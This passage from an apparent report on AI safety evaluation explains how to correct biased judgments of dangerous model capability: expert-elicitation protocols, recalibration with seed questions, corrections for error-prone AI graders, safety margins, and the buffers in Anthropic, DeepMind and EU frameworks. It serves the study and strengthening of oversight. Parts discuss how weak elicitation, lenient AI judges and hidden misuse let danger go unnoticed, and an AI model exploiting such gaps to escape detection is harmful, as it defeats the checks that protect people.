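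The organisers also convert the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10, her lowest value is 4, and she is 60% confident that the true value lies in her range. To convert this to an 80% range, they lower the bottom from 4 to 10 − (10 − 4) × 80/60 = 2.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish at one reef. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. The researchers could check 13 of the 14 answers. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% after discussion.

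Discussion helped most when someone had made a mistake or misread the question. One participant realised that an estimate of 60 starfish should have been 0.6. People who changed a best guess usually moved closer to the truth (the median was 67% of changes), but the groups' averages improved only about half the time. The study had no control group, so a second look at the questions might have helped just as much without discussion.

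Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy. A company that picks evaluators by seniority may therefore gain little, and should include people with different backgrounds.

The protocol also works for probabilities. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used it to judge whether published social science findings would hold up when others repeated the studies. A company could use it to estimate how likely a model is to be over a threshold, without the coarse answer options of Anthropic's survey.

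### When everyone leans the same way

The IDEA protocol shows people how their estimates differ from one another's, which doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose ten evaluators have all seen the same test results, and none of them realises that better tools would double the model's score. They may agree more closely after the discussion and still be just as wrong. Adding more people wouldn't help either. When Hemming and colleagues pooled the estimates of all 58 participants, the 80% ranges still contained the truth only 69% of the time, no better than the average group of five to nine.

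The classical model can give the least biased expert more weight, but its result is still a weighted average of the experts' answers. If the experts put the probability of danger at 2%, 3% and 5% and the true figure is 12%, no set of weights can give a result above 5%. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers might wrongly think the method adjusts experts' answers, as an engineer would adjust a faulty instrument.

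Combining evaluators' ranges can also hide a danger that some of them have noticed. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither of them believes. Averaging their full probability distributions keeps both possibilities. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the endpoints a severe mistake, but Hemming and colleagues did it in their reef study and still got ranges that contained the truth 77% of the time. Averaging endpoints probably does least harm when experts mostly agree. When they disagree, a company needs to know that some of them put the model over the threshold, so averaging the distributions is safer.

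### Correcting a person's probabilities

To remove a bias that everyone shares, the company has to change the numbers. The equation that Van Calster and Vickers used to describe miscalibration can also correct it:

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(stated probability)

The logit is the log-odds. As before, a moves every estimate up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. A company can estimate a and b from seed questions with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a model passed a test whose result the evaluator hasn't seen.

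Suppose an evaluator answers 20 such questions about dangerous abilities. She gives ten of them a 10% chance, and two turn out to be true. She gives the other ten a 60% chance, and eight turn out to be true. The stated probabilities have logits of −2.20 and 0.41, and the observed frequencies of 20% and 80% have logits of −1.39 and 1.39, so

−1.39 = a − 2.20b

1.39 = a + 0.41b

and therefore b = 1.07 and a = 0.95. If she now reports a 5% chance that a new model is over the threshold, the corrected logit is about −2.2, which is a probability of 10%. In the earlier examples, the company guarded a model above 10%, so the correction moves this model from well under the cutoff to right beside it.

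But 20 questions are far too few for a precise correction. The table gives rough 95% intervals for this example and for one with the same frequencies but only ten questions.

| | 10 seed questions | 20 seed questions |
|---|---|---|
| a (best estimate 0.95) | −0.9 to 2.8 | −0.4 to 2.3 |
| b (best estimate 1.07) | −0.1 to 2.3 | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| True probability when she reports 5% | 0.6% to 67% | 1.4% to 47% |
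| The same, assuming b = 1 | 3% to 37% | 4% to 27% |

With ten questions, the company can't rule out a negative b, which would mean that the things she considers more likely happen less often. It can get a narrower interval by assuming b = 1, so that her bias multiplies the odds by the same factor every time. The best estimate is then that her odds are 2.4 times too low, but with 20 questions the factor could be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.1. The company would need about 140 such questions to know the factor to within 1.5 times in either direction.

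The wide interval is still useful because minimax regret requires a limit on the bias. If the company takes 0.8 to 7.1 as the possible range, it should guard a model once the evaluator reports about 2.9%. If it relied on the best estimate of 2.4, it would wait until she reported 4.3%.

### Correcting an AI grader

A company can test an AI grader much more thoroughly than a person, because it can have people label hundreds of answers and compare the grader's verdicts with theirs. Two figures describe the grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The rate at which it accepts answers is therefore

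observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this to language models that judge other models. Its example is a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If this grader accepts 60% of a model's answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. If every answer were wrong, it would still accept 30%. Its errors cancel out when 75% of the answers are right. The grader overstates a model's accuracy below that level and understates it above.

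The correction worked well in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where an AI judge decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. At these values, the correction lowers an observed rate of 6% to about 3.3% but hardly changes a rate of 20%. The researchers' conclusions were the same with or without the correction.

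The correction formula works badly with a poor grader. The lenient graders that Jain and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of about 25%, enough to turn a true score of 40% into about 83%. The formula recovers the 40%, but it divides by 0.21 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which makes any error in the observed rate almost five times as large. If the specificity were really 20% instead of 25%, the corrected score would be 21%, and if it were 30%, the corrected score would be 52%. Even with exact values for both, chance errors in grading 100 answers would leave a margin of error of about plus or minus 33 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1.

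Too few labels cause similar trouble. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether titles that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one set of films, the human-labelled sample contained only three titles missing from the catalogue, so the estimate of specificity depended on those three. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

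The formula fails completely if the grader never finds anything, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge checked conversations in which AI agents handled transactions, and it flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A company that looks for a dangerous ability with such a grader would get the same clean result from a safe model and a dangerous one, so people need to read some of the answers that the grader passes.

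A company may want to label one set of answers and reuse the correction for later models. This assumes that the grader makes the same errors on every model, which is doubtful if a newer model makes more persuasive mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an alternative. It starts with the rate people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's rate on the full test and its rate on the sample. If the labelled answers come from the new model, the company doesn't have to assume that the grader's errors have stayed the same, but it has to pay for new labels for each model.

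### Structured judgment on AI risk

Researchers have begun to use these methods for AI risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the IDEA protocol by SaferAI, a research organisation. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark that rates difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. For each puzzle, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The researchers told them the chance without AI was 25%.

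The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle. After discussion, their estimates were as follows.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Discussion corrected at least one large outlier, when an expert in Group B lowered their answer on the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. But on the hardest puzzle, Group A settled on odds about four times Group B's. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to be strong evidence about real attacks, where many problems are connected.

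If a company had set its threshold at a 50% chance of success, Group A would have put the model over it and Group B under it. Someone who had consulted only one group would have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy. Murray and colleagues reported no seed questions, so nobody can tell which group was closer to the truth. Seven experts answered all the questions, but the researchers excluded two who misunderstood what they had to estimate. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

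*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses IDEA, but gives experts much longer to answer and asks for a range as well as a best guess. A single risk model can have dozens of quantities, and experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. These separate estimates make disagreements easier to locate, but a bias the experts share could still affect all of them.

The best evidence for calibrating judgments comes from forecasts that someone later checked. The virologists who overestimated novices in the laboratory trial were in effect answering seed questions, but they answered only a handful of related ones, too few to estimate a correction.

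### Whether the correction carries over

A correction from seed questions is valid only if evaluators make similar errors on the real question. Hanea and Nane call this one of the main assumptions of the classical model and admit that researchers don't yet know how well experts transfer their skill to neighbouring subjects. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. Estimating the risk of a biological attack requires both skills. The shuffling test doesn't establish whether errors carry over to the real question, because it compares answers to seed questions only with one another.

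A company can't test evaluators on real catastrophes, but it can test them on parts of the problem. Cooke and colleagues advise describing the measurement that would ideally answer the question, even if nobody could carry it out, because this often suggests similar measurements that someone has already made. Instead of measuring whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon, for example, a company can measure how many novices complete a laboratory step with the model's help. It could use such results to correct evaluators' judgments about similar quantities, and allow a wider range for other judgments, such as how many groups would attempt an attack.

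Questions with known answers are scarce, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 of these seed questions for most studies. AI companies could draw on their many unpublished results. They could also use tests on which a model's score rose after someone found better tools, as GPT-4 Turbo's did. A company could show evaluators the early score on many such tests and ask them to predict the later one, which would directly measure how much they underestimate a model after weak testing. The evaluators must not already know the results, which is hard to ensure in a company where people talk to each other, so outside evaluators may suit this test better.

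The bias can also change with each generation of models, as it may have done for programmers' estimates of AI's help. A company can add new seed questions for each model, but it will have only a few at first, so the intervals will be very wide. Meanwhile, it has to decide whether to keep the old correction. Continuing to double an evaluator's odds after she has stopped underestimating danger will cause some false alarms, while continuing to halve the odds of someone who used to exaggerate may make the company miss a crossing. When a missed crossing is the worse mistake, the company should keep upward corrections until new evidence shows they are unnecessary, and drop downward ones as soon as a new generation arrives.

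Evaluators may also react to the correction. Suppose one learns that the company will multiply her odds by 2.4. If she thinks the result will be too high, she can cancel the correction by dividing her odds by 2.4 first. An honest evaluator can cause the opposite error if she learns from her mistakes and raises her estimates to the right level. If the company still multiplies them, the final figure will be too high.

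The classical model reduces the incentive to do this because it leaves experts' answers unchanged and, with enough seed questions, rewards them for stating what they believe. A company that does adjust the answers can mix seed questions in with the real ones, as some analysts already do, and update its correction regularly. If an evaluator lowers all her estimates to cancel the correction, her answers to the seed questions will also be too low, and the next correction will be larger. This works only if she can't tell which questions are seeds. Seed questions about future results are the hardest to recognise, because nobody knows the answers when she responds.

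## Moving the cutoff by a safety margin

A company may know that its evaluators underestimate danger but have too few seed questions to measure the bias and correct their figures. It can instead leave the figures alone and lower the cutoff at which it acts. The safety margin is the gap between this cutoff and the level of danger that worries the company. Its size is hard to choose because a small margin may not cover the error, and one large enough to cover every conceivable error flags every model.

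### Guard bands

Laboratories face a simple form of this problem. Suppose the law limits the mercury in waste water, and a laboratory's readings are randomly a little too high or too low. A sample that reads just under the limit then has almost a 50% chance of being over it, and a laboratory that passes every sample reading under the limit would pass that one too. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legal measurement, describes a stricter rule, in which the laboratory sets a second, lower limit and passes only the samples that read below it. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

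The width of the band depends on what chance the laboratory will accept that a sample reading exactly at the stricter limit is illegal. For a 5% chance, the laboratory multiplies the standard uncertainty (the typical size of the random error) by 1.64. For a 1% chance, it multiplies by 2.33. Laboratories commonly multiply by 2, which gives a 2.3% chance.

A guard band can also protect the party being judged. One of OIML's examples is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h should issue a ticket only when the radar reads at least 107 km/h. An AI company that waits for clear proof of danger before it adds safeguards gives its model the benefit of the doubt in the same way.

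Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a more accurate measurement. OIML's guard bands cover only noise, because OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant bias it knows about. A company whose evaluators are biased in one direction therefore needs a wider margin.

### A bias that stays in the measurement

Factories often leave a known bias in their measurements because correcting thousands of readings by hand takes time and introduces mistakes. The statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, gives another reason that fits AI better. Scientists may find a correction hard to justify when they have observed a bias but can't explain or reproduce it. NIST advises them to report the reading as it is and adjust the stated uncertainty. There is no settled way to make that adjustment. Eurachem,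 a European network of analytical laboratories, finds it difficult to give clear guidance on significant uncorrected bias, and lists doing nothing as one option.

Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, proposed a simple method. The analyst works out the allowance for random error as if someone had corrected the bias, and then shifts it by the size of the bias. If U is the allowance and δ is the bias (positive when readings are too high), the true value may be

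up to U − δ above the reading, and up to U + δ below it.

If either figure comes out negative, the analyst replaces it with zero. In one example, a machine measures parts 4.0 micrometres too short on average, and U is 10.6 micrometres. The true length may then be up to 14.6 micrometres more than the reading or up to 6.6 micrometres less.

To apply this to AI, suppose a company becomes concerned when a model can truly score 50% on some test. Weak elicitation may make the test understate a model's ability by up to 10 points. The standard uncertainty is 4 points, about what chance alone produces on a test of 150 questions. If the company accepts a 5% chance of missing a model that is right at the level of concern, it should act at

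50 − 10 − (1.64 × 4) = 33.4%.

Phillips and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the bias. Using an upper limit on the bias instead extends their method and makes 5% the maximum chance of a miss. If the test actually understates ability by only 3 points, the chance of a miss is far lower.

Some manufacturers have treated bias as one more random error. Random errors partly cancel out, so analysts combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root of the sum. A company that combined its 10 points of bias with its 6.6 points of random error in this way would get a margin of 12 points instead of 16.6, and would act at 38%. If the test understated ability by the full 10 points, the company would miss 31% of models at the level of concern instead of 5%. Phillips and colleagues calculated that when the bias was twice the standard uncertainty, an interval built this way, which should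 have contained the truth 95% of the time, did so less than 80% of the time.

The next table compares cutoffs of 50% and 33.4% for a dangerous model that can truly score 50% and a harmless one that can truly score 40%.

| What the test does to scores | Dangerous model missed at 50% cutoff | Missed at 33.4% | Harmless model flagged at 50% cutoff | Flagged at 33.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understates by 10 points | 99% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 20% |
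| Accurate on average | 50% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 95% |
| Overstates by 10 points | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

If the company is wrong about the direction of the bias and the test overstates ability, the margin causes many false alarms but no extra misses. Raising a cutoff is much riskier. Suppose the company believed that the test overstated ability by 10 points and therefore acted only at 53.4% (50 + 10 − 6.6). If the test actually understated ability by 10 points, the company would miss a model at the level of concern almost every time. Phillips and colleagues' method would have kept the cutoff at 50%, because it replaces negative figures with zero. They added that step to avoid confusing factory staff, but it is worth keeping in a safety rule even though it causes some false alarms.

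Many of these false alarms are early alarms, since models keep improving. If scores on the test rise by 15 points a year, a margin of 16.6 points triggers the safeguards about 13 months before they are needed. The company can compare the cost of 13 extra months of safeguards with the harm a missed crossing might do.

Shrinking the margin can also be worthwhile. Asking four times as many questions would halve the standard uncertainty and raise the cutoff to 36.7%, but more questions alone could not raise it above 40%. Halving the maximum bias through better elicitation would raise it to 38.4%. The company must also know its standard uncertainty fairly well. OIML describes a laboratory that estimated its random error from only ten samples and so had to multiply its standard uncertainty by 1.83 instead of 1.64. Using 1.83 in the AI example would lower the cutoff to 32.7%.

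The 10-point allowance is the least reliable number in the calculation. A company that had to allow for a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's 66 points would flag every model, even one that scored zero. Such a margin works only when the company has done enough elicitation to argue that doing more would raise the score by a modest amount at most.

### Uncertainty factors and how they multiply

Toxicologists often have to set a safe dose for people using only animal data. Traditionally they take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in the animals and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5.

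Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954 as a rule of thumb, and toxicologists only later compared it with data. Regulators now multiply it by further factors if, for example, the animal study was short or found harm even at the lowest dose. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits the product to 3,000.

Multiplying the factors makes the combined margin more cautious than intended, because the worst cases rarely all occur together. Suppose each factor of ten is large enough 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and each true ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with values below 1 as likely as values above it. The product of the factors is then large enough more than 95% of the time.

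| Factors of ten | Product | How often the product is large enough | Product needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 99% | 26 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 54 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.95% | 100 |

With four factors, the traditional method would set the limit a hundred times lower than a 95% standard requires. Each person who chose a factor was being moderately careful, but the factors combine into an extremely cautious limit that nobody chose.

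In 2014, the World Health Organization published guidance on a probabilistic alternative to multiplying fixed safety factors. Someone first decides what the limit should achieve, such as a dose at which no more than 1% of people would suffer a given effect, with 95% confidence. Analysts then describe each factor as a range of possible values with probabilities and calculate the combined range. This makes the level of caution an open choice instead of a by-product of the multiplication.

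An AI company could easily add up safety margins without meaning to. An evaluator might lower a 50% cutoff by 10 points to allow for weak tools, her manager by another 10 for too few attempts at each question, and a committee by another 10 for later improvements. If each allowance covers an independent random error 95% of the time, a total of 17.3 points gives the same confidence, and the cutoff should drop to 32.7%. If all three errors are real biases that push scores down, the company needs the full 30 points and a cutoff of 20%. The company therefore has to decide which errors are random before it combines the margins.

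Phillips and colleagues add biases together with their signs, so a bias of −4.0 micrometres and one of +6.5 leave +2.5. They also subtract any overlap between biases. In one case they judged that 30% to 50% of a new bias was already included in an earlier estimate, so they subtracted 40% and treated the uncertainty about the overlap as a random error. Better tools and more attempts may likewise fix some of the same failures, so making a full allowance for each would count those failures twice. But a company that knows only the maximum size of each bias shouldn't let opposite biases cancel. It can subtract an overstatement only up to the minimum it is confident of, which is often zero.

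Toxicologists can estimate their ranges from data on many chemicals tested in several species. AI companies have no comparable data, but they could start collecting it by recording how much each model's scores rose after its first assessment. Until they have that data, a probabilistic margin for AI would rest mostly on the opinions of the evaluators whose bias it is supposed to cover.

### When a better estimate needs a new cutoff

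American cardiologists recently had to change a set of cutoffs because their risk estimates improved. In 2013 they adopted the pooled cohort equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The equations were based on data from people who had enrolled in studies decades earlier. Smoking had since declined and treatment had improved, and the equations overestimated risk in many newer groups of patients.

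The American Heart Association published replacements, the PREVENT equations, in 2023. It built them with records from more than three million people and tested them on a similar number. The new equations include kidney function, leave out race and can also predict heart failure. Using a national health survey, Anderson, Wilson and Sussman estimated in 2024 that switching to the new equations would lower the average calculated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke among middle-aged and older adults from 8.0% to 4.3%. If doctors had kept the old cutoffs, the number of Americans who qualified for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke would have dropped from about 45 million to 28 million, although nobody's actual risk had changed.

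The guidelines therefore changed the cutoffs along with the equations. For many people with mildly raised blood pressure, the earlier guideline recommended drugs once their ten-year risk reached 10%. The 2025 guideline recommends them at 7.5% or higher on the PREVENT scale, which also counts heart failure. The 2026 cholesterol guideline also adopted PREVENT and lowered its cutoffs.

The old equations in effect included a safety margin that nobody had chosen. Their estimates were almost twice as high as PREVENT's on average, so a statin cutoff of 7.5% corresponded to a risk of about 4%. Correcting the bias while keeping the cutoff would have removed that margin.

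The same thing could happen with evaluators of AI. Suppose a company sets its cutoff at 10% while its evaluators exaggerate the danger, and later trains them to be accurate. Unless it also lowers the cutoff, it will leave some models unguarded that it would previously have guarded. If the company instead sets a low cutoff to allow for weak elicitation, and the elicitation then improves, keeping that cutoff would cause needless false alarms. In the test example, reducing the maximum bias from 10 points to 2 should raise the cutoff from 33.4% to 41.4%. If a framework publishes only the final cutoff, readers can't see how much of it is margin. If it states the level of concern and the margin separately, staff can change the margin when the evidence changes, and outsiders can check whether they had a good reason.

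### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety report may conclude that the risk of a catastrophe is very low, but the reasoning behind that figure could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

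P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a company estimates the risk from a model at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument behind the estimate fails, in which case the risk would be 10%. The full risk is then 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.6%, six times the company's estimate. Even if better test results reduced the estimate to zero, the full risk would still be 0.5%.

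Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flawed argument might overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the stated risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. With the same assumptions, a stated risk of 10% would stay at 10%, and one of 20% would fall slightly. The adjustment therefore matters most for reports of negligible risk.

The 5% is a judgment, which evaluators can reach by assessing each part of the argument separately. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In an AI assessment, these might be the idea that test scores reflect practical ability, the list of ways an attack could happen, and the scoring of the tests. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the list 97% and the scoring 99%, the argument has about a 95% chance of being sound.

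Records of past mistakes can help estimate such figures. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of two leading journals that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that intensive, expensive analyses claiming very low accident risks are often wrong. The risk if the argument fails, 10% in the example, is harder to justify because it applies when the company has misunderstood something.

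A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two independent arguments that each have a 5% chance of failing would both fail 0.25% of the time, and the full risk in the example would drop to about 0.12%. If both relied on the same tests, and each failed in half the cases where the other did, the full risk would be about 0.35%.

Engineers use the same calculation for aircraft and nuclear plants. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system that is claimed to fail once in a billion uses. If assessors are 99% confident in that claim and think the failure rate can't exceed one in a thousand even if the claim is wrong, they can only conclude that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about one in 100,000. Making the claimed failure rate ten times lower would hardly change this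 bound, but halving the assessors' 1% doubt would halve it.

An assessor who can't put an upper limit on the risk if the claim is wrong has to assume that failure is certain in that case. In the AI example, the full risk would then be about 5.1%. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate that, under this assumption, an expert must be 99.91% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 to guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. They consider the method too cautious to be useful on its own.

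The worst case becomes less severe once the system has worked for a while. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Before any use, the worst case consistent with this belief is a failure rate of about 1 in 95. After 50 uses without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,750. METR relied on this kind of evidence when it judged the risk from Opus 4.6 after months of public use. But the calculation assumes that past uses resemble future ones and that somebody notices every failure. An attacker may deliberately try something new and will hide any success, so 50 weeks with no detected misuse for biological weapons are much weaker evidence of safety than 50 successful reactor shutdowns.

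The same 2011 paper describes how a margin helped in a licensing decision. The software that protects Britain's Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. They reviewed the safety of the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it. An AI company could rely less on its estimate of what a model can do if separate safeguards, such as monitoring, would limit the harm from a wrong estimate.

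### Buffers in AI frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, which took effect in September 2023, set its safety margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvements in technique. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still that far below the level of concern. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

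Anthropic chose the sixfold buffer because it exceeded the fourfold interval between tests. A model that falls just short of triggering a warning may have advanced by a factor of four in effective compute by the next test, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the level of concern. That remainder had to cover any training that continued during the tests and any errors in the tests. If weak elicitation hid as much ability as a doubling of effective compute would add, a model could reach the level of concern before the tests gave a warning. Anthropic offered no measurement to show that a factor of 1.5 was enough.

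Anthropic also planned for false alarms. If a model triggered a warning before the next level of safeguards was ready, staff would pause training and study whether the tests had been too cautious. If the buffer turned out to be larger than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous, they would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. A false alarm would therefore delay training for an unknown length of time. If a released model instead proved more capable than the tests had suggested, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

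Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger for full testing but allowed six months of fine-tuning and elicitation gains to accumulate, twice as long as in 2023. If such gains arrive steadily, the margin has to cover twice as much improvement. The company said it left headroom in case someone improved a model, or stole and improved it, in the months after testing. It didn't quantify this headroom and admitted that estimating these future effects was "very difficult".

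Anthropic measured these gains in calendar time because it had no better unit. But a buffer set in calendar time protects less when progress speeds up. If Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, as METR estimated, six months then brought as much improvement as a year had before. A buffer set in effective compute avoids this problem, as long as the measure captures the improvements that matter.

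In the current version, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, which would trigger less demanding safeguards. Early alarms would then cost less. In the earlier cost example, full safeguards cost C and prevented harm worth 10C, so they were worth having once the chance of danger reached 10%. Suppose lighter safeguards cost a fifth as much and prevent half the harm. They are worth having from a 4% chance (0.2C / 5C), and moving up to full safeguards is worthwhile from 16% (0.8C / 5C). The company would react sooner to weak evidence and could wait for stronger evidence before adopting the full safeguards.

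Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also give a warning below the level of concern. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an "adequate" safety buffer between the alert and the critical level but didn't specify the size. The buffer must be larger than the progress a model could make before the next assessment and larger than any ability the tests miss. Otherwise, the model could reach the critical level before the alert. If the company responds to an alert first with more tests, a false alert should do less harm than a false finding that the model has reached the critical level.

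The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for the AI Act, lets each company set the size of its margin but lists what the company must consider. The list includes improvements in a model after its assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. It also includes the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose past assessments were too low has a reason to widen its margin. Anthropic's admission that it recognised an acceleration only afterwards would be relevant evidence.

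Companies that follow the chapter must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model would no longer hold. They still choose the margins, and a smaller margin lets them release a model sooner. But the AI Office could compare a company's margin with the record of its past models. If a company's last three models each gained 15 points on a dangerous-capability test within six months of release, a margin of 10 points for later improvements is too small.

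## Replacing overall judgments with observable criteria

A safety margin allows for a biased estimate of danger, but somebody still has to make the estimate. Emergency doctors can sometimes avoid estimating how likely a fracture is by following a guideline, such as ordering an X-ray if the patient can't walk four steps. Doctors who overestimate the risk of fractures will then usually make the same decision as doctors who underestimate it. AI companies could similarly tie safeguards to things their evaluators can count or time, although the companies have much less evidence than doctors do about which things to measure.

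### How far off doctors' estimates are

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. Of the 723 invited, 553 answered every question, and about half of these were doctors in training. Respondents read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published studies.

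| Condition | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

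Every median estimate is too high, and most of the error was in practitioners' estimates before the test. After a clear chest X-ray, for example, the typical practitioner cut the odds of pneumonia by about the right factor, but had started from an estimate of 80%. Practitioners also misjudged how much some results should change their estimates. A positive stress test should multiply the odds of heart disease by 2 or 3, but practitioners multiplied them by 21. After a normal mammogram, the typical practitioner didn't lower the estimated chance of breast cancer at all.

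These mistakes would affect treatment. Almost three quarters of the practitioners said they would give antibiotics for pneumonia even after a clear X-ray. The answers came from written cases, though, and practitioners may do better with real patients.

Recalibration would be difficult because the bias varies so much between diseases. Before testing, the practitioners overestimated the odds of pneumonia and heart disease by a factor of roughly 2 to 12, and the odds of breast cancer and urinary infection by a factor of at least 17. A correction measured on one disease would be badly wrong for another. An AI evaluator's bias could differ just as much between biology and cybersecurity.

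### A rule with fixed findings

In the early 1990s, Canadian emergency doctors X-rayed most injured ankles, although most weren't broken. Ian Stiell and his colleagues in Ottawa recorded 32 possible warning signs in 750 patients, checked which of them different doctors agreed on, and looked for the combination that best predicted a fracture. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray of the ankle if

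- pressing on the back edge or tip of either ankle bone hurts, or
- the patient couldn't take four steps just after the injury and still can't in the emergency department.

Similar criteria apply to the middle of the foot.

Stiell's team designed the rule to miss as few fractures as possible and accepted many false alarms. The first version, which also sent everyone aged 55 or over for an X-ray, caught all 70 ankle fractures in the original study but cleared only 40% of the patients without one. With only 70 fractures, the true miss rate could still have been up to about 4%, so the rule needed further testing. A 2003 review of 27 studies found that the rules caught almost every fracture and could cut the number of X-rays by 30% to 40%.

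The doctor still has to press in the right place and decide whether it hurts, but she doesn't have to estimate a probability. Two doctors who would have put the chance of a fracture at 5% and 40% make the same decision if they find the same tenderness. The rule's designers told doctors to rely on judgment when the signs are unreliable, for instance when the patient is drunk or has little feeling in the legs.

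### A rule that still needs a judgment

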